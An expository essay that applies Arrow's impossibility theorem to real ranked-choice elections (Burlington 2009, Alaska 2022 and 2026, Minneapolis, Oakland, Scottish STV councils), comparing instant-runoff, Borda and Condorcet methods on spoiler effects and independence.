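The same condition can need different justifications in different uses. Unrestricted domain is doubtful for a criterion such as simplicity but natural for voters, who can change their minds and whose ballots officials cannot predict. Non-dictatorship is a matter of fairness between people, but criteria have no right to equal treatment. Officials may not count one citizen's ballot twice, but an engineer may reasonably give cost twice the weight of appearance, or let safety settle every comparison.

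The defence of IIA as a protection against tactical voting does not apply to the manager, who ranks job applicants by experience and salary, because there are no voters to misreport their rankings. It applies only when people supply the evaluations, since a biased scientist, as Boyer-Kassem notes, can exaggerate a grade.

Although Arrow described his theorem in terms of voting, its conditions still have to be justified when it is applied to elections. Readers of a leaderboard may want to compare any two models, which is a reason to require a complete ranking. That reason doesn't apply to a mayoral election, which only needs to pick a winner.

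## Arrow's conditions and real elections, 2008 to 2026

A city choosing a rule for its mayoral elections can read Arrow's theorem as a serious warning. Any rule that turns ranked ballots into a complete ranking, respects unanimous preferences and treats voters alike must violate IIA. Plurality, the Borda count, instant-runoff and the Condorcet methods all violate it. The Condorcet methods elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one and differ only when majorities cycle. Rules that only name a winner can also have spoilers, since a majority cycle guarantees one under any rule that decides two-candidate elections by majority.

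A spoiler candidate can change the result of a major election. In *The Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, a lecture in Arrow's honour, Maskin (2009) recalls that George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by fewer than six hundred of nearly six million votes. Nearly 100,000 Floridians voted for Ralph Nader, and Maskin thinks a large majority of them would likely have voted for Al Gore if Nader had not been on the ballot.

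But the theorem can also look almost harmless, because a rule violates IIA if it fails for even one profile among billions. The theorem doesn't distinguish a rule that fails in every second election from one that fails once a century. Researchers can now compare methods on actual elections, as Arrow suggested in 2012, because many American cities and Scottish councils release their voters' ranked ballots.

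### Burlington, 2009

Burlington, Vermont, used instant-runoff voting to elect its mayor in 2009. After officials eliminated the two weakest of the five candidates, the Progressive incumbent Bob Kiss, the Democrat Andy Montroll and the Republican Kurt Wright remained. *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election* (McCune and McCune, 2021) gives the ballots at that stage.

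| First choice | Kiss second | Montroll second | Wright second | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiss | – | 2,043 | 371 | 568 | 2,982 |
| Montroll | 1,332 | – | 767 | 455 | 2,554 |
| Wright | 495 | 1,513 | – | 1,289 | 3,297 |

Montroll had the fewest first places, so officials eliminated him. His ballots added 1,332 votes to Kiss's total and 767 to Wright's, and Kiss won by 4,314 to 4,064. Yet Montroll was the Condorcet winner. With his own 2,554 voters and the 1,513 Wright voters who ranked him second, he would have beaten Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477. He would also have beaten Wright, by 4,597 to 3,668.

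*Stable Voting* (2021) points out that Wright was the spoiler. If we strike his name from every ballot, Montroll beats Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477. Plurality would have done worse than instant-runoff, because it would have elected Wright, who loses to both others.

The Burlington ballots can also illustrate a violation of IIA itself if the three candidates stay the same and some voters' preferences change. Suppose that 372 of the 1,513 voters who ranked Wright, Montroll, Kiss had put Montroll first and Wright second. First places would then be 2,982 for Kiss, 2,926 for Montroll and 2,925 for Wright. Officials would eliminate Wright, and Montroll would beat Kiss. No voter's ranking of Montroll relative to Kiss would have changed, but the collective ranking of the two would have reversed.

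Instant-runoff also violates positive association, a condition on Arrow's first list, under which extra support must never hurt an alternative. McCune and McCune show that Kiss could have lost if 750 of Wright's supporters had moved Kiss to the top of their ballots. Wright would then have come last with 2,547 first places, so officials would have eliminated him instead of Montroll, and Montroll would have beaten Kiss by 4,067 to 3,927.

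Burlington's voters repealed instant-runoff voting by 52 to 48 per cent in March 2010, although some people attributed the result to Mayor Kiss's unpopularity rather than the counting method. The city brought the method back for mayoral elections in 2024.

### Alaska, August 2022

Alaska's only seat in the US House of Representatives fell vacant in 2022 when Don Young died. The special election to replace him was the state's first under instant-runoff voting, which Americans usually call ranked-choice voting. The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Nick Begich and former governor Sarah Palin. The ballot data come from Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*.

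| First choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begich | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 | 53,810 |
| Palin | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 21,272 | 58,973 |
| Peltola | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 23,747 | 75,799 |

Begich was eliminated first, and Peltola then beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026. But one-on-one, Begich would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451 and Palin by 101,217 to 63,618. Palin was the spoiler, since Begich would have won without her. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) also identifies Begich as the Condorcet winner, based on the state's records of individual ballots.

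The cause is the order in which instant-runoff voting counts preferences. As *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (2023) explains, officials counted the second choices of Begich's voters but never those of Palin's or Peltola's. A candidate who is many people's second choice can therefore be eliminated before those second choices are counted. If 5,400 of the Palin voters who ranked Begich second had stayed home, Palin would have been eliminated first, and Begich, whom they preferred to Peltola, would have won.

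The counterfactual without Palin assumes that the same people would have voted, with the same preferences. That seems fairly safe, because Begich led Peltola by 8,408 votes, and about a quarter of the 34,049 Palin voters who ranked him second would have had to stay home to cancel that lead.

| | Burlington 2009 | Alaska 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Wright | Peltola |
| Instant-runoff | Kiss | Peltola |
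| Borda count | Montroll | Begich |
| Condorcet winner | Montroll | Begich |
| Spoiler under instant-runoff | Wright | Palin |

Graham-Squire and McCune do not think that the Alaska result discredits instant-runoff. They argue that Peltola had the most first choices, so her supporters would have protested if Begich had won, and that Arrow showed every method with ranked ballots has weaknesses. The first point is fair, but Arrow's theorem does not account for the results in Alaska or Burlington. In both elections the majority preferences form a consistent ordering: Montroll, Kiss, Wright in Burlington and Begich, Peltola, Palin in Alaska. A Condorcet method would have elected Montroll whether or not Wright ran, and Begich whether or not Palin ran. The theorem implies that such a method must fail for some profiles, but not for these. The fault in both elections came from instant-runoff, and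 other rules avoid it.

### Two elections with a cycle

In Minneapolis's 2021 election for the Ward 2 council seat, by contrast, a better voting rule would not have prevented a spoiler. The last three candidates in the instant-runoff count were Yusra Arab, Cam Gordon and Robin Worlobah. According to McCune and McCune, Arab beats Gordon head-to-head by 4,324 to 4,098, Gordon beats Worlobah by 3,708 to 3,635, and Worlobah beats Arab by 4,056 to 4,037. Officials eliminated Gordon and Worlobah won, but Gordon would have beaten Worlobah if Arab had not run. Each of the three loses to one of the others, so there is a spoiler whoever wins.

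McCune and McCune found no other American election without a Condorcet winner in a collection of more than 200. A second soon followed, the 2022 race for school director in Oakland, California, which *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) analyses. The winner, Hutchinson, beats Resnick head to head, Resnick beats Manigo, and Manigo beats Hutchinson. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* counts two elections without a Condorcet winner among more than 300 American ones with ranked ballots and at least three candidates. So Arrow's conditions actually conflicted in fewer than one in a hundred of these elections.

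### How often the rules fail

Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, collected 182 American elections in which no candidate had a majority of first choices. They found most of instant-runoff's faults to be rare. These faults can appear only when there is no such majority, so the rates would be even lower if the collection included elections with one. Of the earlier studies they review, one found two spoiler effects in 170 elections, and another found one election in 147, in Burlington, where instant-runoff passed over a Condorcet winner. Neither study included the Alaska special election.

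The exception was a fault that Arrow's conditions do not cover. A ballot stops counting once all the candidates it ranks are out, so the winner of the last round may have the support of less than half of all voters, as Peltola did when she won with 48.4 per cent of the ballots cast.

Larger collections of elections support the same conclusion. *BallotRank* (2026) tests a new Condorcet method on 18,345 elections that have a Condorcet winner. The paper discusses two in which instant-runoff voting elected a different candidate, including one in Burlington.

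The Borda count does somewhat worse than its success in Burlington might suggest. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) compares five ways of handling ballots that leave some candidates unranked. Depending on the variant, the rate of spoiler effects ranges from 3.3 to 9.6 per cent, and the Condorcet winner loses in 2.6 to 5.5 per cent of cases.

All five variants elect Montroll in Burlington, but his victory is fragile. Under one of them, he beats Kiss by 26,194 points to 23,427. If 692 of the 1,328 voters who ranked Kiss first and Montroll second had listed only Kiss, Montroll would have lost four points on each of their ballots, and Kiss would have won. The Borda count would have given these voters a reason to leave out their second choice, so they might have filled in their ballots differently.

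Scotland offers the largest body of evidence on spoilers. Its councils use the *single transferable vote* (STV), a relative of instant-runoff that fills several seats at once. A candidate who reaches a set number of votes, the quota, wins a seat, and the surplus passes to the next choices on that candidate's ballots. If nobody reaches the quota, officials eliminate the last candidate and transfer the votes as in instant-runoff. Brubach, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections*, a paper they revised in November 2026, took the ballots from 999 such elections. They removed each of the 4,006 losing candidates in turn and checked whether the set of winners changed. These are some of their results:

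| Rule | Elections with a spoiler, out of 999 |
|---|---|
| Condorcet committee (if possible, elects a group whose members each beat every outsider) | 4 |
| Meek STV, a version that lowers the quota as ballots run out | 24 |
| Borda count, no points for unranked candidates | 44 |
| STV as Scotland uses it | 49 |
| One vote each, most votes win | 105 |
| Borda count, unranked candidates score as if ranked next | 165 |

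Under the Scottish rules, only 49 of the 3,473 seats, or 1.4 per cent, would have changed hands. In Edinburgh's Ward 5 in 2022, however, all six losing candidates were spoilers. One of them, an independent, had 17 of more than 13,000 first choices, yet removing him would have changed who won the last seat.

The comparison favours the Condorcet rule, but the voters all knew their ballots would be counted under STV. Brubach and colleagues warn that parties and voters would probably behave differently under a rule that rewards broad support, so they consider their conclusions most reliable for proportional systems like STV.

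### A score for independence

Counting spoilers still only sorts elections into those with a failure and those without. Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, instead give each election a number between 0 and 1 for a given voting rule. They use the rule to rank all the candidates, then remove one candidate from the ballots and apply the rule again. After crossing the removed candidate out of the old ranking, they count how many swaps of adjacent candidates it takes to turn it into the new one. They do this for each candidate, add up the swaps, divide by the largest possible total, which is m(m − 1)(m − 2)/2 for m candidates, and subtract the result from 1.

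For example, instant-runoff ranks Burlington's last three candidates Kiss, Wright, Montroll, in reverse order of elimination. Removing Wright moves Montroll above Kiss, and removing Kiss moves Montroll above Wright, for a total of two swaps. Removing Montroll leaves Kiss above Wright. The largest possible total is three, so the score is 1 − 2/3, or one third.

Sana and colleagues used the score to compare five rules across 1,070 Scottish elections: plurality, the Borda count, STV, and two rules that give one point to each of a voter's top two or top three candidates. The Borda count had the highest score most often. They illustrate the results with a 2022 election in a Renfrewshire ward with five candidates, and so at most 30 swaps.

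| | Borda | Top two | Top three | Plurality | STV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Independence score | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Majority score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The majority score depends on the pair of candidates for which the fewest voters agree with the collective ranking. It is 1 if the ranking never goes against a majority, and 0 if it contradicts a unanimous preference. The score of 0.44 means that only about 31 per cent of voters agreed with the plurality and STV rankings on that pair. In Sana and colleagues' restatement of Arrow's theorem, only a dictatorship scores 1 for independence and more than 0 for majority on every profile.

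STV does badly on this measure, although Brubach and colleagues found it fairly resistant to spoilers on much the same ballots. Sana and colleagues compare complete rankings, while Brubach and colleagues check only who wins. All five rules put the same candidate first in Renfrewshire. To score STV, Sana and colleagues had to turn the order in which it elects and eliminates candidates into a ranking, which Scottish councils don't need. The score is therefore weak evidence of whether STV elects the right people, but it would be useful for an organisation that needs the full ranking.

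Two further points limit what the Borda count's lead proves. The score tests consistency when a candidate leaves, which is not quite Arrow's condition (see the three meanings of IIA above). Sana and colleagues also did not test a Condorcet method, which ranks candidates by majority comparison. Removing a candidate does not change the majority comparisons between the others, so such a method scores exactly 1 on both measures whenever there is no cycle or tie. If cycles are as rare in Scotland as in the United States, it would beat the Borda count in most elections where Borda scores below 1.

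Sana and colleagues also decline to call these conditions "fairness" axioms. They point out that in political elections, stability and agreement with majorities can work against other aims, such as giving sizeable minorities some representation.

### Keeping the conditions and narrowing the preferences

Evidence from real ballots shows how often familiar rules fail, but not which rule is best in principle. Theorists have approached that question by relaxing one of Arrow's conditions as little as possible and finding which rules satisfy the relaxed condition and all the others.

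In his 2009 lecture, Maskin asks which rule meets the conditions most often, given that none always does. He and the economist Partha Dasgupta had published an answer in 2008. They require a rule to always choose exactly one winner. If everybody prefers one candidate to another, the second must not win. The rule must treat all voters alike and all candidates alike, and the winner must not change when a losing candidate leaves the ballot. They say a rule "works well" on a class of rankings if it meets all these conditions whenever every voter's ranking belongs to that class.

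Their theorem compares other rules with majority rule, which elects the Condorcet winner. If any other rule works well on a class of rankings, majority rule does too. And for every other rule, there is some class on which majority rule works well and that rule does not.

Two small classes show how this applies to the Borda count. Suppose every voter ranks the candidates either ABC or CBA. Majority rule and the Borda count both work well, because they elect the larger group's favourite even if other candidates leave the ballot. Now suppose every voter ranks them either ABC or BCA. Majority rule still works well, because the larger group decides every comparison and no cycle can form. The Borda count fails here, because with three voters for ABC and two for BCA, as in an earlier example, it elects B, but it elects A if C drops out.

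Maskin's example is the 2000 US presidential election. He thinks that very few voters ranked Gore last, since Gore stood between Nader on the left and Bush on the right. Excluding the two rankings with Gore last satisfies Black's single-peaked condition, so majorities cannot cycle and majority rule meets every condition. Plurality rule is still vulnerable to spoilers like Nader. Maskin concludes that the impossibility theorem is "too gloomy", because it requires a voting rule to work even for rankings that hardly anybody has.

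The result is a strong argument for majority rule, but it has limits. It compares classes of rankings without accounting for how likely each one is. Outside the classes where it works well, majority rule may produce a cycle and elect nobody, so an election law needs an additional rule for that case. The theorem also assumes that a losing candidate's withdrawal should not change the winner, which defenders of the Borda count dispute.

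### Letting third candidates count

Maskin addresses that dispute in later work with modified IIA, a weaker condition than IIA that leads to the Borda count. It lets the ranking of x and y depend on how many candidates each voter places between them, as well as on which of the two each voter prefers.

Instant-runoff violates even this condition. When 372 Burlington voters moved Montroll above Wright, they put Wright between Montroll and Kiss, so the modified condition allows the result to change. If they had instead moved Wright from first place to last, from Wright, Montroll, Kiss to Montroll, Kiss, Wright, nobody would have stood between Montroll and Kiss before or after the change. The modified condition would then require the same collective ranking of the two. But Wright would again drop to third place in the first count, and Montroll would win instead of Kiss. Under the Borda count,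 the change would give Montroll and Kiss one extra point each per ballot, so the gap between them would stay the same.

The weakness of the approach is that the number of candidates in between depends on who decides to run. The study by Brubach and colleagues suggests that the effect of extra candidates depends on how the Borda count treats incomplete ballots. They asked whether voters who ranked a spoiler first preferred the candidate the spoiler helped or the one it hurt. Under the variant that gives points to unranked candidates, these voters preferred the one it helped in 94 per cent of 224 cases, so a party might gain by running extra candidates. Under the variant that gives unranked candidates nothing, they preferred the one it hurt in 74 per cent of 68 cases, so a party's candidates are more likely to split its vote.

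### Condorcet methods with a weaker independence

Holliday and Pacuit keep majority comparisons and weaken independence in another way. They let third candidates affect a result only through cycles, as their rule Split Cycle does. They also define a spoiler more narrowly than other writers do. Under their condition *immunity to spoilers*, if A would win without B in the race and a majority prefers A to B, then A must still win when B runs and does not win.

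This condition distinguishes the elections above. In Burlington, Montroll would have won without Wright in the race, and a majority preferred Montroll to Wright, so instant-runoff violated the condition. It also violated the condition in Alaska, where Begich would have won without Palin and a majority preferred him to her. In Minneapolis, Gordon would have won without Arab, but a majority preferred Arab to Gordon, so Arab does not count as a spoiler in this sense and Gordon's supporters have a weaker complaint.

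*Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* applies these ideas to general elections like Alaska's, where a primary has already reduced the field to four. It defends a method that officials can explain in a sentence or two. The candidate with the most head-to-head wins is elected, and if several tie, the one among them with the smallest head-to-head loss is elected. Four candidates make six head-to-head comparisons and so six losses, so at least one candidate always has no more than one loss. In Burlington the method elects Montroll. In Minneapolis each of the three leading candidates has one win and one loss against the other two. Arab lost by 19 votes, Worlobah by 73 and Gordon by 226, so Arab wins.

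The paper proves that, for four candidates and when no two margins are equal, this is the only method that meets a list of conditions. One condition is that the result depends only on the margins between pairs of candidates. Adding two more conditions, including immunity to spoilers, extends the proof to five candidates. Holliday, its author, accepts that such a proof does not settle which method to use, since other lists of conditions are met only by other methods.

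### Where they disagree

The main disagreement is about when the position of a third candidate should count. Defenders of the Borda count always treat it as evidence of how strongly a voter feels, while Holliday and Pacuit let it matter only when majorities cycle. Maskin has a theorem on each side. The 2008 result favours majority rule, and the later one leads to the Borda count. Deriving a rule from certain conditions need not commit a theorist to using it in politics, and Holliday lists Maskin among the scholars who have argued for Condorcet voting in American elections.

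The two sides' methods would usually elect the same person. Both would have elected Montroll and Begich, and the Borda variants chose someone other than the Condorcet winner in at most 5.5 per cent of cases. Supporters of instant-runoff value strong first-choice support and can point out that its failures are rare. The Condorcet side can reply that even rare failures are avoidable when there is no cycle. That seems right about the counting, but nobody has yet tested how campaigns and voters would adapt if a large American electorate used a Condorcet method.

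### The votes of 2026

Reformers have had more success with instant-runoff than with either alternative. In November 2026 Alaskans voted by 54 to 46 per cent against returning to party primaries and single-choice ballots, according to *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections* (Huang, 2026), written for FairVote, which campaigns for ranked-choice voting. A similar repeal had failed by only 743 votes in 2024 (Percival, 2026, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*). Voters in Longmont, Colorado, adopted ranked-choice voting, according to another FairVote article, *Ranked Choice Voting Continues Momentum on Election Day 2026* (Mantell, 2026). A measure in Honolulu failed (Winger, 2026, *Ranked Choice Voting Leads in Longmont, Colorado and Irvine, California*). Arrow's theorem could not have helped Alaskans choose between the two systems, because plurality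 and instant-runoff both violate IIA.

The Alaska campaign also included a dispute over spoilers. Two men named Dan Sullivan, one the Republican senator and the other a retired teacher, were on the Senate ballot with Peltola. The New York Times reported that Peltola's allies had recruited spoiler candidates, and state and federal investigators opened inquiries. Peltola denied the allegations, according to Alaska Beacon's *Alaska Division of Elections certifies 2026 election results* (2026).

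Whatever the investigators find, the second Sullivan did not change the winner on the ballots as cast. Peltola had 50.1 per cent of first choices (Gooding, 2026, *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*). A candidate with more than half the first choices beats every rival head to head, and keeps that majority if any rival withdraws. Even if every voter who ranked the teacher first had meant the senator, Peltola would still have won. A majority of first choices guarantees a win under plurality, instant-runoff and every Condorcet method, but not under the Borda count.

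No candidate won a majority of first choices in the race for Alaska's House seat. Begich, who had lost the instant-runoff election in August 2022, was now the incumbent and led with 47.5 per cent. According to Huang, he beat the independent Bill Hill in the final count by 51.35 to 48.65 per cent.
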